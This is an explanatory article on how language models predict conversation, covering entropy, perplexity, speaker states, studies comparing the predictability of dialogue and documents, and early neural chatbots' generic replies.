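# Language models and the unpredictability of conversation

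## How a language model sees a conversation

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a piece of text. Chat assistants and many translation and coding programs run on language models. Developers train the models mainly on documents, such as web pages and books, and many people then have conversations with them.

Predicting a conversation is different from predicting a document. Someone who reads the first half of an encyclopedia sentence can often guess the rest, because a single author is finishing a single thought. But if they overhear "How was your weekend?", they can guess that an answer will follow, but not much about what it will be. Many answers would fit, and the question contains almost no information about the person who will answer. How far this makes conversation less predictable than documents depends on what one measures,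 and a model that predicts replies well may still be a poor conversation partner.

### Predicting the next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, while words like "of" and "wasn't" get very little. The text the model receives before it predicts is called its context. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, but the German *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") takes three.

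To write text, the software uses the model's probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. In the example, once the software adds "all", the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The rule for picking is called decoding, and the simplest rule is to draw at random, with each token's chance equal to the probability the model gave it.

The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. "All the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a reply *u* made of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, after a context *c*:

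$$p(u \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(w_k \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

Products of this kind shrink fast. In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through a very simple model that predicts each word from only the one before it. They estimate its probabilities from 9,332 queries that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The probability of "I want English food" is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, with one factor for each of the four words and one for the end of the sentence. That is 0.000031, or roughly one in 32,000, for an ordinary request. An exact sentence can have a tiny probability without being odd, mostly because so many other sentences were possible.

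Training uses the same calculation. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its probabilities at each position with the token that came next, and adjust the model to give that token a higher probability. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Most chat assistants go through further training on instructions and on people's preferences between replies.

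### One document with speaker labels

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, just as it receives an article. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which distributes software for running open models, explains the conversion. The software stores the chat as a list of messages, each with a role (usually "user" or "assistant") and its content. A template then joins the messages into one sequence, adding special tokens that mark where each message starts and who produced it. It usually ends the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's next message, and the model continues from there.

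If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, many models may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The chat models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones drastically reduces performance.

Base models can answer questions without any special markers. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt with the letter Q, a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and then the letter A. "Charles" becomes a probable next token, and "Darwin" a probable one after it, because the training text contains many lists of questions and answers. A reply is a continuation of a document in which the speaker changes. The product formula applies in the same way whoever is speaking, so the same model can assign probabilities to either person's next turn.

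### Entropy, perplexity and branching

Three related quantities describe how open a prediction is. Entropy is the average uncertainty about what comes next, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has an entropy of 3 bits. If one option has a probability of 1, the entropy is zero.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. Each token has a surprise of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise. "I want English food" carries about 15 bits of surprise across five predictions, or 3 bits each, so the restaurant model's perplexity on it is about 8. On average, the model did as well as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options at each step. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a set of notes, gives the two extremes.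 Perplexity is 1 if the model assigns the whole test text a probability of 1, and it equals the vocabulary size if the model treats every word in its vocabulary as equally likely.

The branching factor converts the entropy of a model's own output into a number of options in the same way. It is 2 raised to the average entropy per token, and one can read it as the number of plausible next steps open to the model as it writes. Some writers also use "branching factor" for perplexity, but the two numbers can differ. A model that puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations has a low branching factor, but it can still have a high perplexity on what people say.

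### Why replies branch

In *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, Lee, Lee and Gan (2025) define the one-to-many property of open conversation as a single context having multiple appropriate replies. In one of their examples, a couple is planning a wedding. One partner says the airline is offering discount tickets on a honeymoon package, but trails off before naming the destination. The five recorded replies name the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. Five different language models wrote these replies and the researchers checked them by hand, so they show what fits the context but not how often people would choose each one. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) has a simpler example. After news of a break-in, good replies include "When was the break-in?", "Was anything stolen?" and a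 question about whether anyone is hurt.

Recorded conversations hide most of this branching, because each remark got only one reply. In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019) computed the entropy of the replies to each distinct utterance in DailyDialog, a collection of 13,000 everyday English conversations. They expect high entropy for "What did you do today?" and low entropy for "What color is the sky?". Yet about 60,000 of the 72,000 distinct utterances occur with a single reply, which makes their computed entropy zero. For many of these, the zero surely reflects a shortage of data, since the speakers could have replied in other ways.

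Most of what determines which way a conversation goes is not visible in its text. Cao and Clark (2017) point out in *Latent Variable Dialogue Models and their Diversity* that replies to "What's your name and where do you come from?" vary from person to person. In *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017) model each valid reply as the product of some setting of hidden variables, such as the second speaker's hobby, that the text does not contain. The speaker state, *z*, is a convenient name for the goals, mood, knowledge and relation to the listener that the text does not show.

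Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the distribution of human replies as a mixture over these states. With a finite list of states it is:

$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(u \mid c, z)$$

One can read the formula as describing two steps: drawing a speaker state that is plausible given the conversation so far, then drawing a reply that a person in that state would give. When the context contains little information about the speaker, many states are plausible, so the replies vary more.

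Suppose a colleague asks "How was your weekend?", four speaker states are equally likely, and each leads to one of two replies with equal probability.

| Speaker state | Possible replies |
|---|---|
| Rested at home | "Quiet, I mostly read." / "I hardly left the sofa." |
| Went away | "We drove to the coast." / "I visited my sister." |
| Worked | "I was in the office." / "What weekend?" |
| Fell ill | "I had the flu." / "In bed with a fever." |

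Each reply has a probability of ¼ × ½ = ⅛. Eight equally likely options make 3 bits of entropy. Now suppose that the colleague already knows the state, say from an earlier message about a trip. Two options remain, which is 1 bit. The missing 2 bits were uncertainty about the person. In general:

$$H(U \mid C) = H(U \mid C, Z) + I(U; Z \mid C)$$

Here *H(U|C)* is the uncertainty about the reply given only the conversation, and *H(U|C,Z)* is what remains for someone who also knows the speaker state. The difference, *I(U;Z|C)*, is called mutual information. It measures both how much knowing the state would help predict the reply and how much the reply reveals about the state.

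Different states can also produce the same reply. Suppose a person in any of the four states says "Fine, thanks" half the time and otherwise gives a reply specific to that state. "Fine, thanks" then has a probability of ½, because all four states contribute to it, and the four specific replies have ⅛ each. Total entropy falls to 2 bits, only 1 of which is information about the state.

The decomposition holds for any definition of the speaker state *z*, so the equation by itself cannot establish that hidden states explain most of the variety in human replies. Knowing *z* may reduce the uncertainty only a little if it includes just the speaker's mood, but leaves no uncertainty if it includes everything, down to the words the speaker is about to say. The equation is useful because it separates two reasons for the variety, which *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) describes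 in terms of goals and wording. Speakers in the same situation may want to do different things, and even a speaker with a settled aim can word it in several ways.

The next token is easier to predict in a document that has reached the words "The square root of 4 is", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, than after the weekend question. If a model gives "2" a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over ten other tokens, the entropy is about 0.11 bits, equivalent to 1.08 equally likely options. Knowing the author's mood would hardly help, since almost any author would finish the sentence the same way. Documents can also be hard to predict, as at the start of a story, and some questions in conversation have one correct answer. But documents have one consistent advantage for prediction, which is that the same author usually wrote the context and the continuation. The earlier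 pages are therefore evidence about the person who wrote the next line. When the speaker changes in a conversation, the latest words in the context come from someone other than the person about to speak.

### Uncertainty in people and in models

High perplexity on conversation can have two causes. People may really be that varied, or the model may be bad at predicting them. If *p*\* stands for the true distribution of human replies and *q* for the model's, the average surprise splits exactly:

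$$\text{average surprise} = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q)$$

*H(p\*)* is the entropy of what people say. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for the model's errors, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the human ones. Kang and colleagues note that ordinary next-token training amounts to reducing this penalty. Given enough representative text, a base model's probabilities should approach the human distribution, but this training cannot reduce *H(p\*)*.

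If each of the eight weekend replies is a single token, a perfect model has an average surprise of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8, and no model with the same context can do better. A weaker model that spreads its probability evenly over sixteen replies, half of which nobody would give, has an average surprise of 4 bits and a perplexity of 16. The extra bit comes from the model's error. Overconfidence also raises perplexity. A model that puts ½ on one of the eight replies and divides the rest evenly among the other seven has a branching factor of only 5.3, but its perplexity on real answers is about 11.

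Giulianelli and colleagues call the human part aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that belongs to the process itself and that a better model cannot remove. They found more of it among human replies in dialogue than among human translations, simplifications or stories. This uncertainty is irreducible only for a given context, though. In the weekend example, mentioning the trip removes two of the three bits without any improvement in the model.

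### What the previous turn settles

Conversation is quite orderly. In their 1973 paper *Opening up Closings*, the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks described the adjacency pair, two turns by different speakers in which the first calls for a particular type of second. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for another greeting, and an offer or invitation for acceptance or refusal. Their basic rule is that a speaker who has recognisably produced the first part of a pair should stop, and the next speaker should produce a second part from the same type of pair.

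People hold one another to the rule, but a conversation can continue after someone breaks it. In an example from Giulianelli and colleagues, "How is your day?" gets the reply "I asked you first". People do notice when the rule is broken, though. Schegloff and Sacks observe that when someone is due to speak and doesn't, the silence counts as theirs, and that to just stop talking can come across as anger or brusqueness.

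The pair type narrows down the kind of reply a model should expect, but not its content. Most replies to an invitation to dinner on Friday will accept or refuse, and a model can learn that from text. The pair type does not determine the reason for a refusal or whether the guest asks to bring a friend. In the weekend example, it rules out none of the eight replies, because they all answer the question.

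Much of that content is new to the person who hears it. People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so the answer is often missing from the conversation so far. A single reply also doesn't reveal everything. Kang and colleagues cite a dialogue from a travel-planning task in which one participant had ten private preferences, including a wish for outdoor seating. The other participant opened by asking how they were doing, and the reply, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks.", revealed none of the ten preferences.

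## Measuring the predictability of talk and of documents

People who call conversation unpredictable may mean that a word in a reply is less certain, given the words before it, than a word in a document. They may also mean that a remark allows many replies that differ in content, not just in wording. Or they may mean only that language models predict conversation poorly, perhaps because their training data contains little of it.

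Text that is unpredictable in one sense can be predictable in another. Suppose a five-word reply has 6 bits of entropy per word, and a 25-word encyclopedia sentence has 4. The reply is harder to predict word by word, but its exact wording has only 30 bits of entropy in total, compared with 100 for the sentence. A choice among eight equally likely ways of saying yes has 3 bits of entropy, although they all give the same answer. A model that was not trained on a group's slang will have a high perplexity on a chat that the group finds routine.

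### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how many bits of information each letter of English carries. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. Using tables of letter frequencies, he lowered the estimate to 4.14 bits by accounting for how common each letter is, to 3.56 by also considering the previous letter, and to about 3.3 by considering the previous two. He had no tables for longer sequences, so he turned to people, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has a vast implicit knowledge of its statistics.

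In the simplest version of Claude Shannon's experiment, someone guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counting as a 27th letter. After a wrong guess, they were told the right letter and moved on. On a passage beginning "The room was not very light", the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in several ways.

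In another version, the guesser kept trying until they found the right letter, and Shannon wrote down how many guesses each letter took. In his example of 102 letters and spaces, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and only 8 took more than five.

These numbers contain all the information in the text. If the guesser had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order, the twin could rebuild the passage from the numbers alone, taking their first guess wherever the number is 1 and their fourth wherever it is 4. The entropy of the numbers is much easier to estimate than the entropy of the text, because the text's complicated patterns show up mostly as a very large share of 1s.

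If *q*ᵢ is the share of letters that took *i* guesses, the entropy per letter, *F*, lies between two bounds:

$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

There are two bounds because texts with different entropies can produce the same guess counts. Suppose 80% of letters take one guess and 20% take two. If every letter was an 80–20 choice between two options, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter, which is the upper bound. If 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were even choices between two options, the guesser would still be right the first time on 80% of letters, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits per letter, which is the lower bound.

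For his main estimate, Shannon took samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He warned of considerable sampling error. He had proved the lower bound only for a perfect guesser, though rough calculations made him fairly confident that it held for people too. A later, larger online experiment gave about 1.22 bits per character for English, according to *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), which reports 1.20 for Ukrainian from another online experiment. Both online experiments suffered from cheating and uneven effort by participants.

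Shannon tested only written text, so his bounds can't show whether conversation is harder to predict. They also don't apply to all documents, since his guessers generally did somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than on ordinary literary English.

### Comments and their replies

Sixty years later, Pang and Ravi (2012), two researchers at Yahoo, measured the entropy of written exchanges in *Revisiting the Predictability of Language*. They wanted to reduce typing on phones by suggesting the next word of a reply. Instant messages were hard to obtain for privacy reasons, so they collected 1,487,995 pairs of comments and first replies that readers had posted under Yahoo News articles in the spring of 2011. Comments averaged 59 tokens and replies 26. For comparison, they took sentences from Yahoo News articles of the same months, which covered broadly similar subjects.

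They then computed the entropy of the next word given zero, one and two preceding words. A larger vocabulary can raise entropy by itself, so they compared samples with vocabularies of similar size.

The news articles had the highest entropy and the replies the lowest when no preceding words were considered, but the order reversed when the two preceding words were included. The readers used their vocabulary less evenly than the journalists did, but the journalists' next word was easier to predict from the two before it. Pang and Ravi suggest that professional writers keep to the conventions of news English, which limit the phrases they use, while commenters aren't bound by conventions or even grammar.

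The replies had higher entropy than the comments once two preceding words were known, even though the replies came from 237,000 people and the comments from about 358,000. A larger number of writers therefore can't explain the replies' higher entropy, and Pang and Ravi left it unexplained.

They also tested how much the comment helped predict the reply. They simulated a phone user who sees five suggested words and picks the right one if choosing it takes less effort than typing it. A model that used only the two preceding words of the reply reduced typing effort by 15.10%. When the model could also suggest words from the comment, the reduction was 15.18%. With the first letter of each word already typed, using the comment increased the reduction from 22.57% to 23.43%. Information about the comment's general topic made almost no difference, and a method that treated the reply as a translation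 of the comment lowered the reduction to 9.03%.

The gain is small partly because replies seldom reuse the comment's words. Pang and Ravi estimated the share of repeated words at about 9%. Knowing a word from the comment reduced uncertainty about the reply's next word, but less than knowing one more preceding word of the reply did.

Pang and Ravi's models treated a comment as an unordered set of words or as a topic, so they used only a small part of what it contains and could hardly tell an invitation from a complaint about an invitation. A modern model reads the whole comment in order and can also use the type of pair it opens. Pang and Ravi thought that the comments held more information than their models were using. Their result shows that a remark's influence on its reply is hard to find at the level of single words, because most of the words in a reply follow from other words in the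 reply. It does not show that the influence is small.

### How entropy changes within a conversation

Xu and Reitter (2016), in *Entropy Converges Between Dialogue Participants*, studied transcripts of 1,126 telephone calls from the Switchboard collection and 1,346 two-person conversations from the British National Corpus. Their model predicted each word from the two before it. They trained it on nine-tenths of the conversations in each collection and measured the average surprise per word in the rest, repeating this until they had measured every conversation.

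In both collections, the average surprise rose over the first 100 sentences. This seems to suggest that conversations become less predictable as they go on, but it probably doesn't mean that for the people in them. The model could use only words from the sentence it was predicting, while a listener also remembers the earlier sentences. If *X* is the next word, *L* the earlier words of the same sentence and *C* everything before that sentence, then:

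$$H(X \mid C, L) = H(X \mid L) - I(X; C \mid L)$$

Xu and Reitter build on the computational linguists Genzel and Charniak's hypothesis that the left-hand side stays roughly constant, meaning that people convey information at a steady rate to someone who has followed everything so far. As a conversation goes on, the earlier sentences help more with predicting the next word, so the last term grows. *H(X|L)*, which the model's surprise estimates, must then rise to keep the difference constant. The observed rise fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because Xu and Reitter didn't measure the other two terms. Genzel and Charniak had found the same rise in written text, so conversations and documents are alike in this respect.

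Conversations differed from documents when Xu and Reitter looked at the speakers separately. They used a program to divide each conversation into topics, and identified which speaker had introduced each one. At the start of a topic, that speaker was bringing in new material and used more surprising words than the other speaker, who was mostly responding. This difference shrank as the topic went on.

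Xu and Reitter's method may account for some of this contrast. When a topic began between two turns, they credited it to the first person to speak for more than five words. Anyone who opened with a short acknowledgement was therefore more likely to count as the responder, and short sentences had less surprise per word in both collections. After they corrected for sentence length, the responder's surprise still started lower and rose, but the initiator's stayed level instead of falling.

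Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, compared speech with writing using a public collection of American English. He reports 1.255 bits per word for transcribed speech and 0.716 for written text. The figure was around 0.6 for essays he asked 18 language models to write.

These numbers deserve little weight. Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter comes to about 2.7 bits for an average word of 4.5 letters, so both of Scharringhausen's human figures are far too low for whole words. They would be reasonable per letter, and his description of the calculation mentions an alphabet of about 45 letters, digits and other characters. He also extrapolated from contexts of at most six symbols, and two of his model samples had negative entropy, which is impossible. Too little text usually makes such estimates too low, and he had less speech than writing, so a shortage of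 data alone probably doesn't explain the higher figure for speech.

The main evidence for higher entropy per word in conversation is therefore Pang and Ravi's comparison, which used plenty of text but contexts of no more than a few words. The conversational text also came from news readers writing to one another in public, who may not write the way friends talk. Higher entropy per word is plausible, but nobody in this line of work has measured it well for ordinary conversation with long contexts.

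### Many people answering the same remark

Measuring how much whole replies vary requires several replies to the same remark. Most remarks in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, have only one reply, but an extended version, DailyDialog++, adds five human-written replies per conversation. Giulianelli and colleagues used 1,028 of its conversations, all shorter than eight turns, and compared them with three other writing tasks.

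| Task | Inputs | Human versions of each |
|---|---|---|
| Translating English sentences into German | 500 | 10 |
| Simplifying sentences | 2,000 | 10 |
| Writing a story from a prompt | 759 | 5 to 92, about 10 on average |
| Replying in a conversation | 1,028 | 5 |

For each input, they picked pairs of human versions and measured how much the two differed, on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare wording, they calculated the share of words or short word sequences that the two didn't have in common. To compare grammar, they did the same with parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. To compare meaning, they used a model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then measured the angle between the two lists.

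Dialogue varied most on all three measures. Many pairs of replies shared no words, and many shared no sequence of two parts of speech. Translations and simplifications varied little, as expected when the writer has to preserve someone else's content. Stories varied almost as much as dialogue in words and meaning, but their grammar was nearly as uniform as that of translations.

The way people wrote the replies may have made them more varied. Two or three people wrote the five new replies to each conversation, so those who wrote more than one could make sure their own replies differed. The writers were also told to avoid short generic replies such as "Sure" and to write at least 8 to 10 words, which excluded some of the most common things people say. But Giulianelli and colleagues note that asking separate people can make replies more alike, if each writes the first thing that comes to mind.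 The stories came from a Reddit forum where writers could read one another's work, which may have made the stories more similar.

This comparison also did not directly test what people usually claim about documents, because nobody in the study wrote the next sentence of an encyclopedia article. Translation constrains what people write much more than the first half of an article constrains the second. Story writing is the closest of the three tasks to continuing a document, and it varied about as much as dialogue in words and meaning. The study is therefore good evidence that conversation leaves people more freedom than tasks with fixed content do, but weaker evidence that a reply varies more than the next paragraph of a story would.

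Some turns leave little choice of reply. In one of the conversations, a speaker says they have a business call they really need to take. All five human replies were short agreements, such as "Okay! Please." or "Sure! Go ahead.", despite the instruction to write longer ones. These two have no words in common, but both let the speaker take the call. In replies like these, as in greetings and acknowledgements, the purpose is highly predictable, and often the wording is too, because custom offers only a few options. A collection that discourages such replies makes conversation look less predictable than it is.

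DialoGPT, a dialogue model from 2020, did not capture this difference between open and closed turns. Its replies to the business call were mostly long statements, and one was "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". Giulianelli and colleagues sampled ten replies for each conversation and found that, on average, the model's replies varied more than the human ones. Their translation model's output varied too little. Ten translators translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, but all ten machine translations used the same phrase. These 2023 results are for small models without preference training, a step that makes later assistant models' output less varied.

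The probability of a whole reply is also hard to interpret because people can agree in many different words, and each wording is less probable than agreement itself. In *Information Value*, Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023) therefore had language models generate up to 100 plausible alternatives to a turn in the same context, and measured the turn's predictability by how much it differed from them. A turn that resembles the alternatives in meaning counts as predictable even if its exact wording was improbable.

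The measure was checked against people's ratings of how plausible a turn was in its conversation. People tended to rate turns as less plausible when they were more distant in meaning or more surprising. On Switchboard, the ratings had a correlation of −0.70 with distance in meaning and −0.51 with the best measure built from word-by-word surprise. On DailyDialog, the correlations were −0.58 and −0.46.

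For sentences from Wikipedia, word-by-word surprise did much better than the best distance measure, with a correlation of −0.56 against −0.23. The materials probably explain part of this. The conversation tests included turns taken at random from other conversations, which are usually about something else. The Wikipedia sentences had been machine-translated into another language and back, so they tended to have faulty wording rather than the wrong subject. The conversation tests were also small, with 100 rated turns from each collection, but they suggest that people judge a reply more by its meaning than by how expected each word is.

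### Hard text and unfamiliar text

If a language model has higher perplexity on chat logs than on encyclopedia articles, the difference could come from either the text's entropy or the model's own error. Comparing the two perplexities seems like a simpler test, but it can't separate these causes.

Perplexities of different kinds of text are hard to compare directly, because perplexity is measured per token and some kinds of text break into more tokens than others. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) prefer bits per byte in *The Pile*, which presents a large collection of text for training language models. A byte is usually one English letter, space or punctuation mark. They convert by multiplying the bits per token by the number of tokens per byte. Across their collection, GPT-2's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) produces about 0.293 tokens per byte, so a perplexity of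 8, or 3 bits per token, comes to 0.88 bits per byte. If unusual spellings in a chat log doubled the number of tokens per byte, the same perplexity would come to 1.76 bits per byte.

The Pile contains 22 kinds of text. Gao and colleagues included chat logs from help channels for the Ubuntu operating system because they wanted real-time conversation, and they included film and television subtitles partly for the dialogue.

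| Kind of text | Share of the Pile |
|---|---|
| Ubuntu chat logs | 0.88% |
| Film and television subtitles | 1.55% |
| YouTube captions | 0.60% |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.62% |
| English Wikipedia | 1.53% |
| Books3, the largest book collection | 12.07% |

The first four rows, which are the closest to conversation, add up to 3.65%. Subtitles have slightly more weight than Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's kind of prose also appears in the academic papers, patents and web pages that make up much of the rest. Subtitles are also mostly scripted by writers who know both sides of the conversation.

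Gao and colleagues warn that the raw scores of GPT-3 (2020) on different kinds of text do not show which kinds it handles badly, because the texts differ in entropy. They suggest comparing GPT-3 with a smaller model trained on the whole Pile. Suppose GPT-3 does 0.3 bits per byte worse on chat logs than on web text. If the smaller model is also 0.3 bits worse on chat logs, chat logs are probably just harder to predict. If it is only 0.1 bits worse, the other 0.2 bits suggest that GPT-3 was trained on too little text of that kind. The correction is rough, since the two models differ in size as well as in training data.

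Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, controlled this better. They trained six models that differed only in their training text, each with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They assembled 546 kinds of text to test them on, including 100 Reddit communities, the message board 4chan, the social network Gab, books and many areas of Wikipedia. Models trained only on general web pages predicted some kinds of text unusually badly, and more training didn't consistently help. Magnusson and colleagues think training data is one of the strongest reasons for differences in how well a model predicts different kinds of text.

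Their results also show that such scores can be misleading as measures of language. One model had a perplexity of 391,171 on academic papers from one collection and 14 on an overlapping set of papers from another. Papers on similar subjects cannot differ that much in entropy. Magnusson and colleagues point out that collections can differ because of how their compilers processed the text, rather than how the authors wrote it. The same could easily happen with conversations if one collection keeps usernames and timestamps and another removes them.

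Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had modern models play Shannon's guessing game. After 100 characters of web text, the models' average surprise was within Shannon's bounds. Shannon took his results to mean that predictability levels off at about that point, but the models kept improving slowly up to about 10,000 characters. As the context grew, the models could predict an increasing fraction of tokens with near certainty.

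One explanation they consider is that a hidden factor affects the whole text, and the model's estimate of it becomes more precise as the text goes on. The author's subject or style could be such a factor, much like the speaker state in conversation. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because the entropy remaining once the factor is known would still have to be very small.

Poetry was harder to predict than web text or Wikipedia, and its predictability seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the poems themselves or to how much similar text the models had trained on. They did not test conversation, and testing it would raise the same question.

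There is good evidence that unfamiliar text raises perplexity, and dialogue was a small part of at least one major training collection. But the scarcity of dialogue can't fully explain why replies are hard to predict, because the human replies in DailyDialog++ would vary even if language models didn't exist. Some developers now train models specifically to predict human turns, but more conversation in the training data can reduce only the model's error, not the variety in human replies.

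### People against models

If people predicted text better than models do, their guesses would help to show how much of a model's perplexity is its own error. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this on web pages in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Sixty people read passages token by token and made 18,530 guesses about what came next. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, as the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each scored between 26% and 32%.

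Part of the gap came from the tokens, since people don't naturally divide text as a tokenizer does. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, though it's unclear how much of that was due to the choice of words.

Naming the most likely token doesn't test the rest of a person's expectations, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So the researchers showed another 54 people pairs of possible next tokens and asked how likely each was to be the right one. The human perplexity they estimated from these answers was worse than that of small models, and worse than Shannon's results would suggest. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an earlier post about the same experiments, converts Shannon's bounds into a perplexity of between 7 and 60 per token. The researchers say their method may have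 made people look worse than they are, because it offered only 11 probabilities to choose from and penalized overconfidence.

Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an experiment on a podcast transcript, in which the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time and GPT-2's guesses were right 36% of the time. These people did about as well as participants in the other experiment did on web pages. The two experiments used different units and procedures, and a podcast isn't necessarily a conversation, but the results don't suggest that spoken words are much harder for people to guess.

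A model that predicts words better can be a worse guide to what people expect. Psychologists often use reading times as evidence of how expected a word is, because people read expected words faster. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), improvements in word prediction at first make a model's probabilities fit reading times better, but past a certain point they make the fit worse. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) also describes the next-word predictions of people and models as qualitatively different, although a model's probabilities usually predict reading difficulty better than people's own guesses do. A model's low perplexity on a conversation therefore doesn't mean that the people in it could have predicted each other's words.

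People in 2022 still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2, even though they were worse at predicting text. According to the researchers' post, this is because predicting text well requires allowing for every reasonable continuation, including details of wording that no reader cares about, while writing well requires only one. Similarly, a model predicting the reply to "How was your weekend?" has to spread its probability over all the answers people might give, while the person replying needs only their own.

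## The first neural chatbots and their dull replies, 2011 to 2019

In the 2010s, chatbots usually searched for the most likely reply. The first chatbots that learned from large numbers of recorded conversations were adapted from translation programs, where this method worked well.

### Replies as translations

Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, treated a post on Twitter as a sentence in one language and the reply as its translation into another. They had noticed that replies often parallel the posts they answer. When someone wrote that the soup they were making "smells gorgeous", another user bet that it "looks delicious too". Ritter and colleagues collected about 1.3 million Twitter conversations and used the first two messages of each.

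A translation program of that period learned a table of matching phrases from translated texts, then built translations from those phrases, favouring combinations that made fluent sentences. When used to reply to Twitter posts, the unmodified program mostly repeated the post, because post and reply are in the same language and the strongest matches were between identical words. It answered the soup post with "i'm slowly making this soup ...... and you smell gorgeous!" Ritter and colleagues therefore removed matches in which one phrase contained the other and penalized replies that shared words with the post.

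Another difficulty was that most words in a reply don't correspond to anything in the post. Software for matching words found an average of 14 reliable matches in a pair of French and English sentences, but only 1.7 in a post and its reply. Ritter and colleagues instead considered every pair of phrases of up to four words and kept the five million pairs with the strongest statistical association. The strongest included "my birthday" with "happy birthday" and "wish me luck" with "good luck", which resemble the adjacency pairs that Schegloff and Sacks described.

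Judges then compared replies to 200 posts. They preferred the program's reply to a human one about 15% of the time, even though Ritter and colleagues had left out human replies that ignored the post. They also compared the program with a method that picked a random reply from those that appeared at least twice in the data, on the theory that something like "lol" could answer almost any post. The judges preferred the program's reply 88% of the time, which was evidence as early as 2011 that people dislike generic replies.

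### Sequence-to-sequence models

*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) replaced the table of phrases with a neural network called a sequence-to-sequence model. Its encoder reads the message token by token and condenses it into a list of numbers. Its decoder starts from that list and produces the reply one token at a time. The model learns through ordinary next-token training on the recorded replies.

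Vinyals and Le trained one model on 30 million tokens of computer helpdesk chats, and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The subtitles didn't show who was speaking, so the researchers treated each sentence as a reply to the one before, although the same character sometimes spoke both. The models had a perplexity of 8 on helpdesk chats and 17 on subtitles, compared with 18 and 28 for simpler models that used only the last few words.

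The helpdesk model could take someone through a connection problem, with questions about their operating system and error message, then a link to a relevant web page. The subtitle model could answer some simple questions. It correctly gave a cat four legs but gave a spider three, and when Vinyals and Le asked about the purpose of emotions, it replied that it didn't know. It also answered that it was a lawyer when they asked about its job, and a doctor when they asked what it did. Either answer is plausible for a film character, but the model had no fixed representation of who was speaking to keep its answers consistent.

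Judges compared the subtitle model with CleverBot, a popular chatbot that Vinyals and Le describe as rule-based. The judges preferred the model's answer on 97 of 200 questions and CleverBot's on 60. On the rest, they called a tie or disagreed.

Vinyals and Le wrote that their model was "optimizing the wrong objective function". In their view, people talk to exchange information and usually have longer-term aims, while the training rewarded only predicting the next turn. They also found the model's answers short and sometimes unsatisfying.

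### Why the likeliest reply is dull

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a similar model on 20 million pairs of subtitles and listed its most likely replies to simple questions. "I don't know" came first for "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?". Better answers, such as "My name is Robert" and "Twenty-five", ranked much lower. When they tested such a model on film dialogue, four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know".

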